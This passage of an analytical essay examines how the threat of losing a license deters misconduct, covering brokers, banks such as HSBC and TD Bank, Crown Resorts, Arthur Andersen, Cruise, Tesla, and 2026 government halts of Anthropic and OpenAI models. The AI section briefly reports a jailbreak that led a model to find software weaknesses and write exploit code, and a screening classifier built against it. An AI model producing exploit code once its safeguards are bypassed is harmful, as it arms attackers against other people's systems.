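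It is uncertain how many brokers keep working under an insurance license after they leave brokerage. The 2022 article found that a little over a third of those who left remained under at least one other regulator. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) reports that 79 percent already held an insurance license when they left. Some may not have kept that license, but the gap between the two figures is large. The 2025 study also found that more than 90 percent kept licenses to sell annuities, so many may not have moved to simpler, less risky work, which would have been a reasonable outcome. Those who had committed misconduct as brokers continued to have higher rates of misconduct in insurance.

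Discipline in insurance also varies greatly by state. Honigsberg and colleagues cite figures showing that some states discipline as many as one in 100 sellers each year, and others as few as one in 1,000. Customers cannot look up a seller's history in one national database, and Honigsberg and colleagues found only three states that included misconduct in their ordinary license searches. Of 1,240 state legislators on committees that oversee insurance, 7.5 percent held a license to sell it. This supports the critics' worry that license holders influence their own regulation, though it does not prove that these legislators protect dishonest sellers.

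A second license can remove most of the penalty for losing the first. Suppose a broker with 30 years of work left earns $100,000 a year, but could earn $90,000 selling annuities under an insurance license or $60,000 outside finance. At the discount rate used for the accountant, a bar that forces the broker out of finance costs about $597,000 in lost earnings. If the broker can move into insurance, the bar costs only about $149,000, so the largest gain from misconduct it can deter is about a quarter as large.

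Doctors probably have fewer such options within the same state. The law forbids anyone without a license to provide medical services, which it defines broadly. Critics object to this broad definition because it stops nurses and other trained staff from competing with doctors. But it also makes it harder for a doctor who has lost a license to do similar work under another title.

### Whether stricter discipline improves conduct

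The best evidence would come from comparing similar professionals before and after revocation became more likely, or professionals who faced the same chance of revocation but had different amounts to lose. The study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires came fairly close to this, but it concerned employees' pay, not licenses. Researchers have mostly studied licensed professions to learn whether strict entry rules raise the quality of service.

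One exception is a 1988 study of American real estate agents by Guntermann and Smith, which found that complaints against agents fell where states spent more on compliance and enforcement, while pre-licensing education requirements had no clear effect. They concluded that states should shift money from entry requirements to enforcement. Svorny describes their data as very weak. Complaints are also a problematic measure, because customers may complain more when they believe a regulator will act.

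Studies of how licensing affects quality have had mixed results. Carroll and Gaston found in 1981 that states with stricter licensing had fewer licensed electricians, and that states with fewer electricians had more accidental deaths from electric shock. In another study the same year, they found that lawyers scored higher on measures of quality in states with the strictest licensing. Findings can conflict even within one occupation. Carroll and Gaston linked strict licensing of real estate agents to more houses standing unsold for over six months, but Johnson and Loucks found that customers made fewer complaints per transaction when there were fewer licensed agents.

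None of these results shows whether professionals behave better because they fear losing their licenses. The electrocutions may have happened because people who could not afford an electrician did the wiring themselves, even if every licensed electrician was careful. The lawyers may have been better because stricter states required more training or failed more applicants. Many researchers also measure strictness by the share of applicants who pass the licensing exam, which depends on the applicants' ability as well as the board's standards.

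A fall in misconduct after stricter discipline would not by itself show that the threat of losing a license deters professionals, because a regulator can also reduce misconduct by removing repeat offenders. Financial advisers with a record of misconduct were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend in a given year, so about 3 percent of them would do so. If FINRA had replaced all of them with advisers who behaved like those without a record, the yearly rate of misconduct would have fallen by almost a third, from 0.60 percent to about 0.41 percent, even if the threat of removal had deterred nobody.

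Removing offenders from an industry works only if they stop offending. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules to push brokers with bad records out of the industry. Honigsberg and colleagues found that the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to give up their FINRA registration, but 98 percent of them were registered to sell insurance at the time of the study. Their customers may have less protection than before, because many state insurance regulators rarely take action and few make it easy to find out about a seller's past.

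## Why regulators rarely revoke the licenses of large firms

Revoking a license harms the public more when more people depend on the firm, so the owners of a large firm have less reason to fear it. When a medical board revokes one doctor's license, that doctor's patients have to find someone else. If a regulator revoked the charter of a very large bank, millions of customers could lose access to their accounts for a time, tens of thousands of employees could lose their jobs, and depositors at other banks might panic.

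### How size weakens the threat

In the condition for compliance, g ≤ pV, the probability p includes the chance that the authority will revoke the license after proving misconduct. Suppose the authority can prove half of all violations. A small firm has a license worth $90 million, and the authority revokes in half of the cases it proves, so the license deters gains up to $22.5 million. A large firm has a license worth $900 million, but the authority would revoke it in only one proven case in 100, so the license deters gains only up to $4.5 million. The large firm probably also has more to gain from misconduct, because it has more customers.

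Revoking a license destroys the value of the license itself, among other things. *Charter value, minimum bank capital requirement and deposit insurance pricing in equilibrium* (Acharya, 1996) shows that closing an insolvent bank with a valuable charter can waste that value. Suppose a bank has assets of $95, debts of $102 and a charter that would be worth $36 if the bank stayed open and lent prudently. It is $7 short today, but its future profits could cover the shortfall five times over. If the regulator closes the bank and those profits disappear, the $36 is lost and someone still has to cover the $7.

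A regulator who considers only future consequences will be reluctant to close an insolvent bank with a valuable charter. Owners who foresee this have less reason to avoid insolvency, much as they would if they expected a bailout. The charter's value, which was supposed to make the owners careful, also gives the regulator a reason to spare them. But an insolvent bank that stays open may gamble on resurrection, taking large risks in the hope of becoming solvent again.

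The $36 overstates the loss to the public, however. If some of the bank's profit came from a lack of competitors, closing it would pass that profit to other banks, or to customers if new competitors offered them better rates. Closure wastes only what a replacement can't easily reproduce, such as the bank's knowledge of its borrowers. A regulator should therefore be less reluctant to close a bank whose charter is valuable mainly because it is protected from competition.

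Revoking one license warns all the other holders, which gives a regulator that oversees thousands of small firms another reason to carry out its threats. A regulator that oversees four or five very large firms has few others to warn, and each revocation makes the public more dependent on the firms that remain.

### HSBC and the fear of a hearing

In 1992, Congress gave the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises American national banks, a specific power to terminate the charters of banks that launder money. Under the U.S. Code section titled *Violation of provisions of chapter*, if a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the OCC must announce its intent to terminate the charter and must schedule a hearing. If the conviction is for breaking the rules on anti-money-laundering programs or reports of cash transactions, the OCC can choose whether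 to do so.

Even after a mandatory hearing, the OCC can let the bank keep its charter. It must consider whether senior managers knew of the crime and whether the bank had policies meant to prevent it, cooperated with investigators, and has since improved its controls. It must also consider whether the local community would still have adequate banking services without the bank, which favors a bank whose customers would have no alternative.

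The 2012 case against HSBC, a British bank with a large American subsidiary, tested this law. From 2006 to 2009, the subsidiary put Mexico in its lowest category of money-laundering risk and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. At least $881 million in drug money passed through the subsidiary, some of it from the Sinaloa cartel. Other parts of HSBC removed identifying details from payment messages so that customers in Iran, Cuba and other countries could evade American sanctions.

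*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, gives the most detailed account of what followed, drawing on internal Treasury emails. By September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended asking HSBC to plead guilty. On September 10, Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial trouble, particularly in Europe and Asia.

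The next day, the agencies held a conference call. OCC officials said that after a guilty plea, the head of the OCC would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on the charter, and that they could not rule out a hearing. British regulators replied that HSBC was the second most important bank in the world for financial stability, and that even the threat of revocation could cause a global disaster.

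In November 2012, Attorney General Eric Holder offered HSBC a *deferred prosecution agreement*, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the firm keeps its promises for a set period, in this case five years. HSBC admitted the facts and paid about $1.92 billion. The government prosecuted no HSBC executive or employee for the violations, and prosecutors dropped the charges when the agreement expired in December 2017.

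It is unclear how much damage a guilty plea by HSBC would have done. The Justice Department asked the Treasury for guidance, and Treasury officials replied that they could not meaningfully assess it. British officials gave the direst warnings, but they had an interest in protecting a British bank. HSBC might also have kept its charter after a hearing.

The evidence about motives is incomplete too. The committee never officially adopted its staff's report, and the emails show only what Treasury officials understood about the Justice Department's reasons, since the department had not produced its own records. Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. Two months later, he told the House that his remark had been misconstrued and that banks were "not too big to jail", but the emails fit his first statement better.

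If the emails are a reliable guide, the 1992 law may have partly defeated its own purpose. Congress linked revocation to conviction to make revocation more likely, but the risk to the charter gave prosecutors a reason not to seek a conviction. HSBC's owners then avoided the penalties of both conviction and revocation.

HSBC still behaved as if it had something to fear. Its executives traveled to Washington to argue against a guilty plea, and *The Economist*, which the committee staff cite, noted that its share price rose on the day the authorities announced the settlement. But the bank also had enough bargaining power to soften an offer that Holder had presented as final. Under an early draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would lose the whole year's bonus. The final version covered only senior executives and made the loss of the bonus possible rather than automatic.

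### TD Bank pleads guilty and keeps its charter

The American subsidiary of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024. It was the tenth-largest bank in the United States, according to the IRS announcement *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice in *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, and five employees helped one of them. In the *Plea Agreement* (2024), prosecutors added that senior executives had held compliance spending flat while the business grew, although they understood that the controls were failing. Regulators had already penalized the bank in 2013 for weaknesses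 in the same controls.

The choice of charges mattered for the bank's charter. The bank pleaded guilty to one count under the general federal conspiracy statute, which the 1992 provision does not list. Its holding company pleaded guilty to the program and reporting offenses, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus*. The provision covers convictions of national banks, not of the companies that own them. On a plain reading, neither plea required the OCC to hold a hearing on the charter, or even allowed it to start one under this provision.

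One aim of the conspiracy was to launder money, and a conviction under the money-laundering statute's own conspiracy provision would have made a hearing mandatory. Prosecutors did not mention the charter among their reasons for accepting the plea, so it is unclear whether they chose the charges to protect it. They wrote that they had considered the possible harm to employees, investors and customers, most of whom had played no part in the crimes.

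The bank and its holding company paid authorities more than $3 billion in total. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) also lists five years of probation, a three-year monitor under the plea agreement, and a four-year monitor required by the Treasury's financial crimes agency. The OCC also limited the bank's growth, which was the most unusual part of the penalty.

### Crown Resorts keeps casinos it was unfit to run

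Australian authorities faced the same problem with Crown Resorts, which ran casinos in Melbourne and Perth and was about to open one in Sydney. In February 2021, Patricia Bergin, a former judge who led an inquiry for the state of New South Wales, found Crown unsuitable to run the Sydney casino. She concluded that criminals had probably laundered money through the accounts of Crown subsidiaries, and that Crown had dealt with tour operators linked to organized crime.

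In October 2021, a royal commission in Victoria under Ray Finkelstein also found Crown unsuitable to run its Melbourne casino. Crown had underpaid gambling tax and failed to protect customers with gambling problems. Victorian law allowed the regulator to cancel a casino license if the holder was no longer suitable, but Finkelstein advised against immediate cancellation because it would harm the state's economy and many innocent people, including the casino's thousands of employees. In March 2022, a third inquiry found Crown unsuitable to run its Perth casino and also recommended giving it time to reform.

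The Victorian government put a special manager in Crown's Melbourne casino for two years, with power to overrule its board. A firm normally keeps its license unless the regulator decides to revoke it, but under the new law Crown would lose its license after the two years unless the regulator was satisfied that it had become suitable. This made the threat of revocation more believable, because a regulator that doubted Crown's reforms could no longer avoid revocation by putting off a decision.

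The government also raised the maximum fine the regulator could impose from A$1 million to A$100 million. The old maximum was trivial for a casino of this size and cancellation was too drastic, so the regulator had lacked a serious penalty it could realistically use. In March 2024, the regulator decided that Crown could keep the Melbourne license.

### Arthur Andersen and a penalty that nobody could reverse

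Prosecutors who hesitate to seek a large firm's conviction are often thinking of Arthur Andersen. Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. As federal regulators began to investigate Enron, Andersen employees destroyed many documents. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstruction of justice in June.

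The Securities and Exchange Commission does not let convicted felons audit public companies, so Andersen agreed to stop auditing them by the end of August. The firm had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong, but by then Andersen had almost no business left.

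The Andersen case showed that an appeal is of little use to a firm if the penalty has already destroyed it. It also showed that most of the damage may occur before a firm formally loses its license. Many clients left Andersen soon after the indictment, because a public company needs an auditor whom investors trust. A bank might lose depositors in the same way, which helps explain why British regulators feared even a threat to HSBC's charter.

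The risk of mistaken revocation also weakens the incentive to behave well. If e is the chance that an honest holder loses its license by mistake in a given year, the condition for compliance becomes

g ≤ (p − e)V.

The license's value, V, is also smaller because even an honest holder might lose the license. In the original example, a license worth $90 million deters misconduct that would gain the holder up to $45 million. If honest holders faced a 2 percent chance of mistaken revocation each year, the license would be worth about $76 million and would deter misconduct only for gains up to about $37 million.

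Prosecutors used deferred prosecution agreements more often in the years after Andersen's collapse. In 2005, the accounting firm KPMG admitted to helping clients evade taxes and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial if it complied with the terms. Only four very large accounting firms remained, and losing another would have left big companies with even fewer auditors to choose from. Prosecutors already had guidance to consider harm to innocent people, and Holder had written a version of it in 1999 as deputy attorney general.

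Prosecutors may have drawn too broad a conclusion from Andersen's collapse. Andersen was especially vulnerable because the conviction took away its right to do its main work and its clients could leave easily. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff examined public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found that none had failed because of its conviction. But prosecutors presumably avoided convicting the firms they thought most likely to collapse, so Markoff's finding does not prove that they could safely have convicted HSBC. TD Bank's guilty plea shows that a large bank can survive a conviction, at least when the charges do not trigger a hearing on its charter.

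### Caps, monitors and partial suspensions

Regulators can more easily carry out a penalty that does less harm to the public. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, from increasing its total assets until it improved its management. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Existing customers could keep their accounts and loans, while the bank's owners lost the profit they would have earned from growth.

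The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap in June 2025, after the bank had improved its governance and risk controls and completed an outside review of the changes. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the cap an unprecedented punishment and reported that the bank's shares surged when it ended, which suggests that investors thought the cap was costing the bank money. The cap's effect on the bank's conduct is less clear. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed later penalties against Wells Fargo, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in the interest of investment clients, but these penalties may be for earlier conduct, so the list does not show that the bank kept misbehaving under the cap.

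The faster a firm would have grown, the more a cap costs its owners. Suppose a license brings in $10 million this year and that this profit would grow by 5 percent a year. With d = 0.9, the license is worth about $172 million. If a cap holds the profit at $10 million for seven years and growth then resumes, the license is worth $129 million, so the cap costs the owners $43 million, or a quarter of the license's value. The cap costs about $11 million if the profit would have grown by only 2 percent a year, and nothing if it would not have grown.

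The OCC dealt with this weakness in its *Consent Order* (2024), which capped TD Bank's assets at their level on September 30, 2024. If the bank misses its deadline for fixing the problems, the OCC can order it to shrink by up to 7 percent, and by up to another 7 percent in each further year of delay. Five maximum cuts would leave the bank about 30 percent smaller. Before paying a dividend, the board must certify that the bank is devoting enough resources to fixing the problems, and the bank needs the OCC's consent to open any new branch.

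These restrictions have not stopped the bank from making more money in the United States. Place (2026), in *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*, reported rapidly growing profits there and a plan to open 100 new branches. A bank can earn more without growing by replacing less profitable assets with more profitable ones. But the order seems to have made compliance a priority. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reported that TD had spent US$561 million that year on American anti-money-laundering repairs and planned to finish its own repair work in 2027. The cap remains until the OCC is satisfied and terminates the order.

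A monitor mainly raises the chance of detection. The monitor in TD Bank's plea agreement reports to prosecutors, who can extend the appointment. If a monitor raises the share of violations that an authority can prove from 10 percent to 50 percent, every penalty can deter violations that are five times as profitable. But a monitor does not give the owners more to lose, so it works best with a penalty that the authority is willing to impose.

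A regulator can also suspend just the part of a license connected with the misconduct. Crown opened its Sydney hotel and restaurants in December 2020, while Bergin's inquiry was still under way, but the regulator did not allow gambling there until August 2022. Suspending a whole license is easier when customers have alternatives, as they did when California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise.

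The following table compares three penalties for the firm that would have grown by 5 percent a year, assuming that the authority can prove half of all violations. The chances in the third column are illustrative, but they reflect the idea that an authority uses a penalty less often the more it harms the public.

| Penalty | Cost to the owners | Chance that the authority imposes it after proving a violation | Largest gain deterred |
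|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | $172 million | 2% | $1.7 million |
| Seven-year cap on growth | $43 million | 80% | $17 million |
| Transfer to a new operator, with nothing for the owners | $172 million | 25% | $21 million |

The cap costs the owners only a quarter as much as revocation but deters misconduct with gains ten times as large. To match the cap's deterrent effect, the authority would have to revoke the license in about one in five proven cases. In general, a smaller penalty deters more than revocation whenever its cost multiplied by the chance that it is imposed is higher.

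Even if the authority imposed a growth cap in every proven case, the cap would deter misconduct only when the gain was no more than about $21 million, and a firm that could gain $50 million would accept the risk. An authority can raise that limit by increasing the penalty for each repeated failure, as the OCC's order does. It also needs a way to take the whole license value from the owners without taking the service away from the public.

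### Replacing the owners

The authority can do this by transferring the business to another operator and paying the old owners nothing. The bank in the earlier example has assets of $95, debts of $102 and a charter worth $36, so a buyer who takes over all three gets a business worth $29 more than it owes. The depositors lose nothing, the new owner keeps the profitable relationships with borrowers, and the old owners lose their stake. Even if half of the charter's value disappeared with the old management, the business would still be worth $11 to a buyer. A transfer therefore avoids most of the waste that Acharya describes and makes the threat easier to believe.

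In September 2008, American regulators seized Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, and sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion. The branches opened as usual the next day, but the shareholders lost almost everything. Washington Mutual was failing, however. The owners of a solvent firm seized for breaking the law would be much more likely to fight in court, and the regulator would need clear legal authority to take the business without paying for it.

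The 1992 law on money laundering makes such transfers easier by protecting anyone who acquires the bank in good faith. Without this protection, a buyer might pay for the charter and then lose it because of the seller's crimes. But the old owners may be able to sell at a good price before the authority acts, like a taxi medallion owner who cheats and then sells the medallion before it is revoked. The provision excludes purchases made to evade the law, but a sale to an honest buyer could still leave the people who profited from the misconduct with most of the charter's value.

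Crown Resorts changed hands in this way in June 2022, when the investment firm Blackstone bought it for about A$8.9 billion. All three states had by then found the company unsuitable. New ownership may have helped it win back the regulators' approval, but the old shareholders received the purchase price. James Packer, who owned about 37 percent and whose influence over the company Bergin had criticized, received more than A$3 billion. A transfer punishes the owners only if the authority keeps the proceeds or imposes a penalty large enough to take most of them.

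A transfer also requires a capable buyer. Often only another very large bank can take over a very large bank, and the combined firm is then even harder to discipline. If the business consists mainly of people, they may leave. Many of Andersen's partners and clients moved to the four remaining large accounting firms, so the companies it had audited found new auditors, but hurriedly and without an orderly sale. Since 2010, American law has required the largest banks to plan how they could be wound down without causing a wider crisis. If such plans work, closing a bank would do less harm to the public, so its owners would have more reason to believe that the authorities would close it.

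## Permissions for AI systems that were suspended or withdrawn

Few people depended on driverless taxis in 2023, so California could stop a company from running them without causing the kind of public harm that deters regulators from closing a large bank. Authorities have since threatened Tesla's licenses over the names of its driver-assistance features and halted access to two of the most capable AI models. In each case the company changed its behavior, but not always as charter value theory predicts.

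### Cruise loses its driverless permits

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It needed permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars with nobody at the wheel and to offer them to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission had overlapping authority over driverless cars, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). California did not limit the number of permits, and Cruise's rival Waymo also held them. The permits were therefore valuable because of Cruise's technology and its lead over newcomers, not because they protected it from competition.

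On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video of the collision but not of the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to show the full video, but that a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings and they did not mention the dragging.

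The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, effective immediately. According to KQED, the DMV acted because of safety concerns and because Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the collision. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. Three are that the cars were not safe for public use, that people on the road needed immediate protection, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The other covers any act or omission by a company that makes its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV set no end date, but it told Cruise what it had to do to get the permits back. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

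Cruise later paid fines of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. It paid another $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement in which it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. The total, about $2.1 million, is less than Cruise lost on an average day in 2023. Investors had valued the company at about $30 billion in 2021. That figure was probably too high by 2023, and it covered Cruise's prospects everywhere, not just in California. But even if the California permits were worth only $1 billion, losing them permanently would have cost Cruise nearly 500 times as much as the fines.

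Within two days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service throughout the country, although the DMV had no power outside California. It updated the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives. In 2024 it returned to the roads in Arizona and Texas with safety drivers. Cruise made these changes after it lost its permits, but the prospect of losing them had not made it tell the DMV everything.

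A valuable permit can encourage a company to hide an accident. Suppose a permit is worth $90 million and the authority revokes it after 30 percent of the serious accidents that companies report. Reporting an accident then costs the holder an expected $27 million. If the holder hides the accident, the authority has a 20 percent chance of finding out and always revokes the permit when it does, so hiding costs an expected $18 million. Raising the permit's value makes this problem worse, because the holder risks losing the permit either way and the risk is greater if it reports. If the permit were worth $900 million, hiding the accident would save the holder an expected $90 million instead of $9 million.

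### How far the suspension explains the closure

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It might have quit even if Cruise had not been suspended, since Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and Argo had never been suspended. But both of GM's reasons were stronger after Cruise had spent a year without driverless service while Waymo expanded.

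A suspension and competition can together close a business that would have survived either one alone. Suppose, for example, that a robotaxi company expects to lose $2 billion a year for five years and then earn $3 billion a year forever. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the business is worth about $8.6 billion.

| Change to the company's prospects | Value of the business today |
|---|---|
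| None | $8.6 billion |
| A suspension adds two years of losses before profits begin | $3.5 billion |
| Competition cuts the later profit to $2 billion a year | $3.3 billion |
| Both | −$0.8 billion |

The owner would do better to close the business only in the last row. GM's forecasts are not public, so the example can't show that this happened. But it does suggest that a suspension the authority intends to be temporary can still destroy a young company, because most of the company's value lies in distant profits and its owner has to pay for every year of delay.

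The closure also suggests that Cruise may have had less to lose than it seemed. If GM already doubted that the business would ever make money, the permits were worth much less to GM than the prices outside investors once paid would suggest, and GM had less reason to insist on caution and candor to protect them.

### Tesla drops the name "Autopilot"

Tesla faced a slower process and a milder threat. It holds one California license to make cars and another to sell them. From May 2021 it advertised driver-assistance features on its website as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system could make trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat, but drivers had to supervise the cars constantly. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports that the DMV filed accusations against both licenses in November 2023, arguing that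 the advertising justified suspending or revoking them. Tesla then renamed one feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept the name "Autopilot".

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that both names misled customers and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licenses for 30 days. The judge found that Tesla had followed an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The DMV accepted the findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalties (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before a 30-day suspension of the sales license would begin.

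The DMV did not say why it spared the manufacturing license. A suspension would have threatened work at Tesla's Fremont factory, which employs about 20,000 people, so the decision resembles the Australian authorities' reluctance to close Crown's casinos.

According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could avoid the remaining suspension by confirming either that it had dropped the name "Autopilot" or that its cars could drive without a human actively monitoring them. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward with a problem. But it stopped using the name in its California marketing, and the California DMV announced on February 17 that the company would keep both licenses (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

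A 30-day suspension would probably have cost Tesla far more than editing its advertisements to drop the name Autopilot. California is the company's biggest American market, and Californians registered about 200,000 new Teslas in 2024, or roughly 16,000 every 30 days. If Tesla earned $6,000 on each car and half the buyers would have waited, a suspension would have cost it about $48 million. Tesla may also have had commercial reasons to give up the name, because it had stopped offering basic Autopilot on new cars in January 2026 and was steering buyers toward a subscription to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Electrek describes the change of strategy as convenient.

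The case is still the clearest example here of a company changing its conduct to protect a license. Tesla knew what it had to do, could do it easily, and had a deadline. However, the order only affected how Tesla described its cars and didn't change the way they drove.

The chance to correct the problem also meant the threat did nothing about past misconduct, and Tesla kept any extra sales the two names had brought since 2021. A company that expects a warning and time to comply has a strong reason to obey the final order but little reason to behave well before it arrives. Such warnings are fairer when a company could not have known its conduct was illegal, but Tesla had known the DMV's view since at least 2023.

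### A review that developers may decline

Developers of general-purpose AI models had no comparable federal license to lose when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required several agencies to set up a review of new models within 60 days. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

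The agencies first had to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks or find weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

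Each of these steps is voluntary for the developer. The order also states that this part of it does not authorize a mandatory license or advance approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review could miss important models if major developers declined to take part or the agencies defined the category too narrowly. The order does not define the category. Because the threshold depends on classified tests, a developer may not know whether a model has crossed it until officials say so.

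Formally, the order gave developers no permission that the government could revoke. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to stop a developer from offering two models.

### The halt to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, a frontier developer, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. On June 12, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

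The administration was concerned about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly".

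Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, writing that the letter did not give details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. That claim is compatible with Sacks's account, since officials could have approved the model before learning of Amazon's report.

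Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, halting Fable 5 did little to keep these abilities from attackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But the government had reason to worry about more than one demonstration, because a broader jailbreak could have exposed the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model.

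Neither side published an estimate of what access to the models was worth. Anthropic kept selling all its other models, so its direct loss was the additional revenue from two new ones for less than three weeks. Uncertainty about future releases may have mattered more, since Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public and investors would have to consider whether the government might halt its next model too.

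Anthropic quickly worked with the government to train a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give officials more early access to powerful new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests.

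On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach foreign military or intelligence services, which officials called diversion risk. Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

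### Rules that Anthropic could not have read beforehand

The Commerce Department relied on a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military and intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if those users did not receive the software's code or underlying technology.

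Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops this objection. A person who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works. The department might reply that a foreign company could collect enough answers to train a copy, but the essay notes that the rules don't treat a merely possible transfer of technology as an export. It adds that the rules let companies share finished programs with foreign nationals in the United States, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the code behind them. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

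Whoever is right about the law, a developer reading the rules on June 11 could not have learned what kind of jailbreak would make it lose access to its customers. Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised this problem in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked Lutnick what evidence he had required, whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the controls lifted.

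### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to partners the government had approved. They cited security concerns. At the time, they were still designing the review that the executive order called for. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

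OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It agreed to the request and released the model to around 20 partners on June 26, a restriction it had not expected, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

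*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events amounted to licensing without a law, because officials had decided what standards a model must meet, who could use it first, and when the public could have it. No company had to cooperate, but each had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of review by courts or Congress, especially because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

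OpenAI was publicly unhappy with the arrangement but accepted it anyway, which suggests that it did not feel entirely free to refuse. In the administration's defense, officials requested the restriction rather than ordering it, and it lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI also had reasons to cooperate besides fear, such as avoiding blame if someone used the model in an attack.

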